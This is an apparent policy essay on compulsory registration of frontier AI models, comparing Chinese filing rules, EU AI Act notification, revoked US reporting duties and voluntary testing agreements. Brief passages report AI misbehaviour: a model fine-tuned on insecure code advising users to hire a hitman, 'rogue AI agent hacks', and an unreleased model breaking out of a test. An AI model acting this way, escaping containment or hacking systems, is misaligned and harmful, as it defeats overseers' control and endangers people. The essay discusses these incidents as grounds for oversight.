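In August another developer finds that its model can shut down a water plant, and tells the registry. Officials search for models of similar size whose entries list no such test, and find Heron. They can do this because every company has filed the same information in the same form, which separate public reports would not guarantee. They ask Northgate to run the test, which shows that Heron has the same ability, and they suspend its registration until Northgate has a safeguard.

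How quickly a suspension takes effect depends on how often customers check the registration. An insurer that looked up the number only when it signed the contract would keep using the model indefinitely, and one that checked monthly could keep using it for up to a month. Hadfield raises the possibility of checking the registration with every request a customer sends to the model. That would stop Heron in seconds, but an outage at the registry could then stop every registered model in the country. A signed digital certificate that Northgate had to renew every hour might be a reasonable compromise, since a short outage would do no harm and a suspension would take effect within an hour.

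Northgate would want a way to challenge the decision. Besides a hearing, it could have safeguards like those for emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act, though those orders did not depend on the act's register. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying an order, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million a day.

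Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Department would order the operator itself to slow or shut down a system, with a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, Broadband Breakfast reports. This is quicker than suspending a registration if the operator cooperates. Suspension would be more useful against a developer that refused or was abroad, because its customers would have to stop using the system.

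Suspending a model for only some users is harder. Anthropic could not cut off only foreign nationals when the June export order required it, because it had no reliable way to check nationality, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). A register of models would not have helped, because it does not identify the people using them.

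### Fine-tuned copies

Developers constantly produce new versions of a model by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further for a particular purpose. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI first described it, and McKernon and colleagues counted at least fifty by 2024. They propose one entry for each family, borrowing from the American drug register, where pills that differ only in dose can share an entry. The developer would file a full new entry only if a version exceeded the most capable earlier one by, for example, 20% in size, computing power, training data or a dangerous ability. For smaller changes, it would report only the new version's name.

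Taken literally, the rule would let a developer double the computing power behind a model without filing a full entry. If each new version used 19% more than the last, the fourth would use about twice as much as the original (1.19^4 ≈ 2). Measuring from the last full entry would fix this, and the twice-yearly updates would eventually reveal the growth anyway.

Fine-tuning is harder to deal with when it changes a model's behaviour a great deal using little computing power. Hadfield mentions an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it began advising users to solve marital problems by hiring a hitman. Measuring the extra computing power used would not reveal such changes. A test of dangerous abilities might reveal some of them, but according to the 2024 design, reliable tests did not yet exist.

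Someone else may also do the fine-tuning. If a small legal software firm adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training to Heron, it increases the total by 1%. The July FRONTIER Act counts the original training towards its threshold, so on one reading the firm would become a frontier developer. It would be far too small to register but would have to publish a report on a model it knew mostly through Northgate's documentation.

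### Open weights and models used only inside a company

Suppose Northgate had released Heron's weights for anyone to download. A suspension would still bind American companies required to check the registration of the models they used, but it would not stop criminals or users abroad from running the model. Even an honest buyer might not recognise a renamed copy. The registry could record a digital fingerprint of the original file, but any fine-tuning changes the fingerprint.

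Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own work should have to check that the model is registered. She wrote that such models were then considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so not yet at the frontier. That is a weak reason to leave them out now that the best open models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones. An open model's entry would be most useful to officials before release, when the release can still be stopped, but under all three designs the developer can release the model as soon as it registers. A 30-day waiting period would give officials time to read the entry. If they could also extend it whenever they were worried, the scheme would be close to licensing.

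When a company uses a model only internally, there are no customers to check whether it is registered. The 2023 and 2024 designs both base the duty to register on deployment, so neither would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, and say that governments should eventually get access to information during development. The July FRONTIER Act went further. It would require large developers to register before developing a frontier model and to send the government summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

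A model register could work in two stages. Developers would file a short notice when they begin a large training run, and a full entry before anyone, including their own staff, uses the model. The notice would contain little more than a name, a location and the planned computing power, and some of the models would never be finished. But officials would learn who was building what while there was still time to ask questions.

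## Registers and reporting duties that already exist

The EU already requires an early notice of this kind for the largest models. China tests chatbots before the public can use them. The United States had a reporting duty for less than 15 months, until a new president cancelled it. McKernon and colleagues judged in 2024 that such efforts had not yet brought oversight of frontier models up to the level of other industries.

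### China's filing systems

China's registration rules first covered algorithms. Since March 2022, companies whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file the algorithms that rank, recommend or generate their content. Within ten working days of launch, a company must submit the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a summary for publication. Officials then have 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain what is missing. The service can run in the meantime, so this is registration rather than prior approval. The first public list, in August 2022, had 30 entries, with short descriptions of how algorithms at Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other companies choose what people see.

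China's 2023 rules on generative AI describe the process as filing (*bei'an*), but in practice a company has to complete it before opening the service to the public. The company applies through its local cyberspace office and submits a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials also test the model, first locally and then at national level.

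A technical standard, first issued in 2024, sets the pass marks for the self-assessment. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from subversion of state power to discrimination and unreliable medical answers. At least 90% of the model's answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should. Some of the questions it should answer concern China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by training its model to decline anything sensitive.

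These tests make filing close to licensing. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the public only on 31 August, when the government cleared the first group of services. The regulator does not publish processing times, but a common estimate is several months, because officials may make a company correct its chatbot's answers more than once.

Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals in the table come from two reports by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet: *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

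| Date in 2026 | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 955 |

About two new filings have arrived each day since May. If a service waits four months on average, roughly 250 services are in the queue at any time.

The right-hand column counts apps that call a model someone else has already filed. Their developers need only register with a local office. Registrations are growing much faster than filings, and rose from 68 in May and June to 224 in September and October. An app must show users the filed model's name and number, so customers can check it much as Hadfield wants buyers to. The public list gives the model, the company and the filing number, but not the self-assessment or the test questions, which stay with officials.

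The counts are weak evidence on whether the system favours large firms, because they include only approved applications. A researcher would need to know how many applications officials refused, how long each company waited, and whether small companies did worse. Still, with 1,245 entries, the scheme is unlikely to admit only the largest firms, and the group cleared in August 2023 included the start-ups Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax as well as Baidu and ByteDance.

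The division into filing and registration probably helps companies that already have a filed model. A start-up that builds a tutoring app on Alibaba's model deals with one local office, while a start-up that trains its own model has to prepare the test questions and wait for national clearance. The paperwork costs little compared with training a competitive model, but a wait of several months puts the start-up at a disadvantage because models go out of date quickly.

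China's algorithm rules set a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, for failing to file. Companies fear the fine less than being ordered to suspend a service or being unable to launch it at all. The tests also deal mainly with what a chatbot tells the public, so a developer could file a model without officials learning whether it can break into computer systems.

### The EU's duty to notify

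The EU's reporting duty depends on how much computation goes into training a model, regardless of who uses it. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. If a developer approves a plan on 1 June to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission by 15 June, even though training won't reach the threshold until a third of the way through and release may be months away. According to the act's preamble, developers can know early that a model will pass the threshold because they allocate computing power before training starts.

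The notification has to show that the model meets the threshold. The provider can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider has to wait six months and bring new evidence before asking again. The duty to notify also covers openly licensed models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which its AI Office discusses with providers how they assess and reduce risks. The AI Office has held these dialogues since August 2025 and calls them its first choice for checking compliance. Providers may answer more candidly in them than they would in response to a formal demand, but outsiders can't tell whether a provider changed anything as a result.

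The Commission doesn't give the number of notifications in its account. It says most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, but the list of signatories doesn't show how many notifications there were. A company can sign without having a model above the threshold, and Meta refused to sign.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would let researchers and rivals see which providers the heavier duties cover. But *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission would not even say which model versions were available in the EU.

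Under a separate duty, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. Days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and believed another 20 were missing. By that count, about a third of the expected summaries were absent a year after the duty began. The lab could count the gaps only because the summaries are public, so outsiders cannot do the same for notifications.

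### What the Commission can do since August 2026

For its first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to escalate in four steps:

1. It sends a formal request for information, with a deadline.
2. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office evaluates the model itself.
3. It requires the provider to reduce a risk.
4. In serious cases it restricts the model's availability, or has the provider withdraw or recall it.

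The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three quarters of it, while a company above that threshold could be fined no more than 3%. The act requires proportionate fines, which makes such a large fine on a start-up unlikely, but the cap itself favours large companies.

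The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent two sets of requests. One concerned the safety and security of models, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced ones. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in the dialogues. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks the maximum fine. Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its developer, which gives officials information the developer does not control.

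The summer's hacking incidents were an early test of whether developers would report problems to European officials. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The official did not say how long before. In September a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen, but the spokesman did not threaten to recall a particular model.

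### The EU's public database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also provides for a searchable public database, but it lists AI systems by use, such as ranking job applicants or grading students. Providers must register a system before putting it on the market, and public bodies must record that they use one. Entries on policing and border control go into a section that only authorities can see.

A provider can decide for itself that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a standard layout. Article 49(2) requires the provider to register that system anyway. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement as part of the AI Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Industry largely welcomed the idea, but some legislators saw a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

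An open letter on the European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators* page argued that the public would no longer know which providers had exempted themselves from the high-risk rules, so people harmed by a system could not challenge the exemption. It also argued that honest providers would lose business to competitors that avoided the cost of the rules by exempting themselves in private. This argument is the opposite of the usual complaint that registration damages competition. More than 50 organisations and experts signed the letter, according to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*.

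Legislators largely agreed with the critics and kept the registration duty, although the industry had welcomed its proposed removal. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* explains that, under the deal reached in May 2026, providers that claim the exemption must still register but can submit less information. The package became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July.

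The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission will not open the database for registering high-risk systems until the second half of 2027. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, points out that the package delaying the rules did not move the separate article on registration. Read literally, that article may have required companies to register since 2 August 2026, even though the database does not exist yet.

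### The American reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, made developers report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A developer had to report its training activities, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days at full speed.

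The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Reports under that law are normally confidential. Anyone who wilfully fails to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A frontier developer could easily afford the fine, but the threat of prison is serious.

The Commerce Department ran a trial survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on any covered training run or cluster they planned for the next six months, and then to answer the department's questions. The department expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies. It never finished the rule because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025.

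Outside estimates suggest that the first models above 10^26 FLOP reached the public the following month, so the duty ended just as it was about to matter. It was too short-lived to show much about whether reporting works, but it does show how easily a duty created by a president's order can be ended. Repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress. Hadfield finds it striking that the United States has no registration regime for AI.

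### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The replacement is a set of agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the office that is now CAISI access to their major models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the arrangement and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI can learn more from testing a model than the Commerce Department could have learned from a form, but it can test only the models that companies give it.

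The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 concerns what companies do internally. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company promises controls on its models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and models that hack into systems unintentionally. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check these controls, and a board committee makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories also promise to meet regularly to set standards.

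Six executives signed the accord with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord therefore covers a different group from the five companies with government testing agreements, which include Microsoft but not Meta.

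The accord doesn't require government approval before a model is released. None of its four layers gives an official a decision to make, and the auditor's report goes to the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. A company could release a model the day after an audit found problems without breaking any stated term, as long as its board addressed them.

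Any approval comes from what the government does outside the accord, as with the "green light" for GPT-5.6. One launch is weak evidence of a general system. A company has no published criteria to meet and no refusal it can appeal against, so it may face the delay of a licence without the legal protection that usually comes with one.

The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did that without adding a duty to report, the government would still depend on the companies for information, because the accord does not commit them to giving officials copies of the audits. The meetings on standards would also let the six companies write the practices that a later law might adopt, much as Anthropic's safety framework became the model for state laws.

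### Four questions about each scheme

| Scheme | Who must report | What | Who sees it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI filing | Public services able to sway opinion | Self-assessment, labelling rules, keywords, test questions | Officials; the public sees the name and number | The service cannot lawfully open |
| EU, model notification | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Proof that the model meets the threshold; more on request | The Commission | Fines, and in serious cases restriction or recall |
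| EU, high-risk database | Providers of systems for listed uses | Description of the system | Anyone, except for police and border entries | Fines, once the rules apply |
| US, Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; owners of large clusters | Training plans, security, test results | Commerce Department | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| US, CAISI agreements | Nobody; five companies volunteered | Access to models | CAISI | No legal penalty |
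| US, White House accord | Nobody; six companies signed | Nothing to government | The company's board | No legal penalty |

The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of these schemes because it involved an unreleased model. China's system applies only to public services, so it would not have covered the model. The accord, had it existed, would have put the model under OpenAI's own controls without requiring any report to the government. CAISI might have tested the model later, when OpenAI was preparing to release it.

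Officials could have learned from the EU notification that the model existed, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP and OpenAI meant to sell it in Europe. Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to models that a company does not release. But officials would not have learned from a notice about the model's size that it could break out of a test. The revoked American order would have come closest to warning them, because it applied from the planning stage, did not depend on release, and required the results of safety tests. Even so, officials would have learned of the danger only if OpenAI's tests had found it before the model escaped.

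## The case for and against compulsory registration

A register can only give officials information that developers already have, so the case for one depends on how much of that information officials could get in other ways. Supporters think they could get very little. Opponents mostly accept that governments know too little, but they worry about what a register might turn into, which models it would miss, or who would end up running it.

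### What governments can't find out for themselves

The argument for compulsory registration, as Hadfield makes it, has four premises:

1. Governments cannot regulate what they cannot see.
2. Most of what they know about frontier models is what the developers have chosen to tell them.
3. Telling them more would cost little compared with training a model.
4. A register can start before anyone agrees on how dangerous AI is.

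Hadfield supports the point about voluntary disclosure by comparing AI with older technologies. An official who doubts a carmaker's safety figures can buy the car and crash-test it. Patents explain the workings of many products, and university engineers can build and test alternatives. A frontier model costs too much for a university to train, and nobody can predict its behaviour from its design. Officials can pay for access to a chatbot and question it, but they won't learn how often users ask about a given danger, or whether the company changed the model after the test. CAISI's agreements narrow this gap in information, but only for the companies that signed them.

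The slogan that governments cannot regulate what they cannot see is too broad if it covers all law, since courts punish fraud and award damages without a list of the tools people used. It is more convincing for preventing accidents, because officials have to know beforehand which companies could cause one.

The cost of disclosure looks small. If three employees on $300,000 a year spent two months preparing an entry, it would cost $150,000, or about 0.3% of the $56 million or more that a company would pay to rent the computing for a model at 10^26 FLOP. Audits cost far more than a form, and industry critics of the June 2026 federal draft complained about its "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Agreeing on the form's definitions may also take longer than filling it in. The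 Institute for Security and Technology points out that officials still have no settled definition of a reportable incident under a cybersecurity law that Congress passed in 2022.

Hadfield notes that the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award disagree about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are sure that it threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun is sure that the idea is ridiculous. A register could help either side. If LeCun is right, years of unremarkable test results would give governments a reason to leave the industry alone. But someone has to choose the questions, and choosing to ask about biological weapons but not the manipulation of children reflects a view about which dangers matter. A register therefore requires some agreement about the dangers, though less than a safety standard does.

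### Reporting as a remedy for capture

Laffont and Tirole's model implies that an industry's power over its regulator depends on what the legislature doesn't know. A register could reduce that power by making every developer answer the same questions. Suppose a company tells a Senate committee that a test for sabotage would take six months and delay its next release. If the register shows that two competitors finished the same test in three weeks, officials can challenge the claim without running the test themselves.

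Compulsion matters because voluntary disclosure can reward companies for staying silent. A company that finds and reports a dangerous ability attracts attention that a company that never looked avoids. On a compulsory form, a company would have to disclose that it had not tested for an ability, and officials could ask why. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, makes a similar case for independent monitors inside AI companies. He welcomes the industry's interest in the idea but wants a law requiring monitors at every company.

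Equal reporting requirements help less when all the developers share a position. If they all want to avoid a rule, each may describe its own tests in a way that makes the rule look unworkable, and officials will have no independent evidence to check the entries against. An agency can also withhold what it learns, which is how capture works in Laffont and Tirole's model. A confidential register would therefore inform the agency, but the agency might still keep the information from Congress.

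No direct evidence shows that a register of this kind reduces capture. China's filings mainly concern what chatbots tell the public, the EU has not published its notifications, and the American requirement ended too soon to judge its effect. The case for registration rests on theory and on the long use of registers for drugs and chemicals.

### Whether registration grows into licensing

McKernon and colleagues write that their register is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. A few lines later they list measures it could make possible, including licences, compulsory off-switches, audits, and limits on who may use the most powerful models. They see this as a benefit because officials could introduce such measures if the evidence justified them, but developers have good reason to see the same measures as future burdens.

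China's record gives the worry some support. Its 2022 rules let companies file an algorithm after launch, but its 2023 rules require them to finish filing a chatbot before it opens to the public. However, officials wrote the 2023 rules separately, for a technology they considered riskier, rather than turning the older register into a licence. They left the algorithm filings as they were and later introduced a lighter local registration for apps built on a filed model.

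In the United States, proposals for licences have not needed a register first. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and CSIS describes how policy then moved away from that idea and towards published safety frameworks. Approval has returned to the agenda by other routes:

- The June 2026 executive order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports, yet OpenAI still waited for a "green light" before it launched GPT-5.6 broadly.
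- The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House in November, would make developers submit models to the National Security Agency for a review of 30 days, or 60 with an extension. They could release a model if the agency missed its deadline.
- Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed charters would license companies, and those worth $1 billion or more would need a vote of Congress to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

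The July FRONTIER Act combines a register with a power to stop models, though neither depends on the other. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart" that comes with a "big stick".

Registration makes licensing easier, since an office that approves models needs a list of them. The larger danger is a power to suspend a model's registration on vague grounds, such as Hadfield's "significant enough risks". An official with that power can demand almost anything from a company in return for not suspending its model, and registration then works like a licence. A statute can prevent this by stating which findings justify a suspension, how long it lasts, and which court can overturn it.

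### Dean Ball's objection to a central regulator

Putting one agency in charge of the register also gives developers a reason to capture that agency. It will need people who understand frontier models, and most such people work for frontier developers. The categories on the registration form could also favor large companies. The R Street Institute argues that these companies can use their knowledge to get officials to define types of developer in ways that shift compliance costs onto other firms.

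Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes the fullest case against a central AI regulator. He expects officials to defer to the developers they supervise, but he worries more about pressure from people and institutions whose work AI threatens. He observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. Lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies have more to lose, and together they are among the strongest interest groups in American politics. A single AI agency would give all of them one place to apply pressure. They might ask it, for example, to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open.

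Ball also has practical objections. He expects an AI regulator to have too small a budget and outdated computer systems, and to be slow to adopt the AI tools it would need. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips had the same budget and computer problems, even though both parties in Congress supported the controls. He also doubts that companies would share commercial secrets with an agency that might use them in an enforcement case, or pass them to another agency that would.

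Most of these points count much less against an office that collects forms than against a regulator that makes decisions. A lawyers' association gains nothing by lobbying a registrar who can't restrict a model. The workload would also be modest. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies. If the register covered that many, and each company filed four new models a year with two updates per model, it would receive 180 filings a year, or 18 for each member of a staff of ten. FRONTIER would fund its register through fees on the companies, which would protect it from the budget cuts Ball describes. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues in its title that the bill does too little to set up an agency, which is the opposite of Ball's complaint.

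McKernon and colleagues want government staff to keep the register so that the people monitoring AI can work closely with those writing the rules. They warn against outsourcing it, noting that reliance on private credit ratings contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis and that investigators of Boeing's recent crashes and failures faulted a system that let the company certify parts of its own work. This does not resolve Ball's objection about trust. Companies will write more guarded entries if they expect prosecutors to read them, and it will be easier to fine them for lies than for vagueness.

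### Small models with large abilities

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Training R1's base model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Even at the chips' rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second, which real runs never reach, that is roughly 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

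DeepSeek then distilled R1 into an existing Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1, by training it on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's own worked solutions. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the same problems, compared with the 63.6% that DeepSeek reported for OpenAI's o1-mini. Skill at contest mathematics isn't dangerous, but a developer could transfer a dangerous skill in the same way. A register with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would list neither R1 nor the distilled model.

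A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that might take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show why a threshold that counts only training compute could be wrong by a factor of 100.

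As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. Ball puts the gain in efficiency at about 400% a year, which, taken literally, means that the same computation achieves five times as much. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 2 × 10^25 in a year and 8 × 10^23 in three. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial models will pass 10^26 as chips get cheaper. The register would fill with unremarkable models while missing some that match today's frontier. Raising the threshold, the only change that FRONTIER would let the Commerce Department make, would shorten the register but leave out even more of the capable models.

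It is also unclear which computing should count toward a registration threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP on data that took another 2 × 10^25 to generate would have to be registered only if generating the data counts. Two states could answer this differently, and a developer would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept it below the threshold.

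Hadfield never meant the threshold to mark where danger begins, and mistakes do less harm in a register than in a licensing scheme, since the developer of a harmless model that exceeds the threshold only has to complete some paperwork. This argument does not address dangerous models that fall below the threshold. McKernon and colleagues partly cover those with a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models with high-risk training or abilities. Ansari treats training compute as a useful first screen, to be combined with controls on how people use the models. Cloud companies could run many of those controls, but Ansari finds none of them adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself.

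### Registering companies instead of models

Ball and Yale law professor Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier and expect that group to change much more slowly than its models do.

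A covered company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and how it had looked for them. It would also report decisions likely to produce a large gain in capability. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new way of combining old models, so nobody would have to decide when a fine-tuned copy becomes a new model. The duty could extend to risks that a list of models would not show, such as the theft of a secret training method, an employee sabotaging safety checks, or hundreds of small models working together.

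One argument for a spending threshold over a trigger based on dangerous abilities is that developers would have a good reason not to test for those abilities if not testing let them escape regulation. A spending threshold applies whatever the tests find.

The approaches miss different cases:

| Case | Duty above 10^26 FLOP | Duty above $1 billion a year in AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| A small reasoning model from a leading company, such as OpenAI's o3-mini in 2025 | Probably missed | Covered |
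| A very large model used only inside a leading company | Covered, if the duty starts before release | Covered |
| A capable model from a frugal developer | Missed | Missed |
| A start-up's small model trained on data about viruses | Missed | Missed |
| An ordinary model above the threshold from a mid-sized firm in 2029 | Covered | Missed |

DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million chip-hours would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Nearly 180 runs of that size in a year would cost $1 billion, though a developer would reach that total sooner because it also pays for salaries, experiments and data. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, and say they have no very good answer to that. They are less worried about large companies splitting their spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already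 have tests for common control.

FRONTIER combines the two approaches by testing both a model's computing power and its developer's spending. If a register lists only companies, and customers check only that the developer is registered, officials can't stop one dangerous model without suspending every product the company sells. Basing the duty to register on the company but also requiring it to list its models would solve this. Adding McKernon and colleagues' lower threshold for high-risk models would cover the start-up in the table.

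### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers can't recall copies of their models. Ball nonetheless thinks the benefits of open frontier models currently outweigh the added risk, though this could change.

Registration suits open developers better than most other rules would, because it requires information they already have on the day of release. Duties that apply after release are harder for them to meet. McKernon and colleagues include a duty to describe monitoring after release, but an open developer would have nothing to report, and officials should accept that as a truthful answer.

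The duty on buyers could do more harm. Suppose a hospital runs an open model that a small firm has adapted for medical records. If the hospital can be fined for using an unregistered model and can't tell whether the adapted version needs its own entry, its lawyers may advise it to buy a registered model from a large closed provider instead. Open developers would lose customers without having broken any rule. A safe harbour for buyers who check that the original model is registered would remove most of this risk, but officials would then know less about the adapted versions.

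### Secrecy, theft and public scrutiny

A confidential register concentrates secrets that are now spread among several companies. McKernon and colleagues list what a thief might find, including the locations of data centres, the names of people with access to a model, and test results that point to its most dangerous abilities. They propose limiting access to approved officials and following international security standards. Collecting less information would protect these secrets better. Officials can identify the largest models from a range of computing power used in training, such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, without storing the training method, and they could read the most sensitive test results at the company's offices.

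The other complaint about secrecy is that it protects companies from the public, and one of McKernon and colleagues' arguments for confidentiality makes this harder to dismiss. They say a private register would be easier to set up partly because it would face "less public scrutiny" and less resistance from AI companies. Those are practical advantages, but they would also make capture harder to detect.

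Hadfield answers that a register informs the state, and that legislators can require public disclosure separately. The July FRONTIER Act shows how the two could work together. A developer could redact trade secrets from a public report, but it would have to justify each redaction and send the full text to the Commerce Department. State attorneys general could request the confidential incident reports and risk summaries. A federal office would find it harder to ignore a warning that up to 50 other offices might have read, but each additional reader would also make a leak more likely.

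### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts the US government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Since a 1985 Supreme Court decision on lawyers' advertising, courts have usually allowed rules that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, if the rules are reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts also do not generally treat laws requiring companies to file tax returns and financial reports as violations.

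In 2024 a federal appeals court found that two California reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment, largely because they made companies express opinions on contested questions. One required social media companies to report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other required companies to assess how their online services might harm children and to give the state the assessment on request. A register that required AI developers to express similar opinions could be challenged on the same grounds. Confidentiality alone may not save it, because the reports in the second case would have gone to officials and not to the public.

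Most of the proposed entries are facts, such as the number of parameters, the computing power used, and which tests the developer ran. Asking developers what risks they believe their models pose is closer to requiring the assessments that the court rejected. A register that required only test results and left officials to judge the risk would be easier to defend in court, but it would lose the developer's own view, which may be the most informative part. The state laws on frontier AI face the same legal uncertainty, because they make companies publish assessments of catastrophic risk. States could defend these laws by citing their interest in preventing mass deaths, which is stronger than their interest in how a website moderates insulting posts.

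### What the state laws already provide

A federal register might add little to what California, New York and Illinois already require. According to FPF, the June federal draft closely tracked the state rules on safety frameworks, and California requires a report on each new model and summaries of the risks from internal use. Saxena reports that a separate California law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

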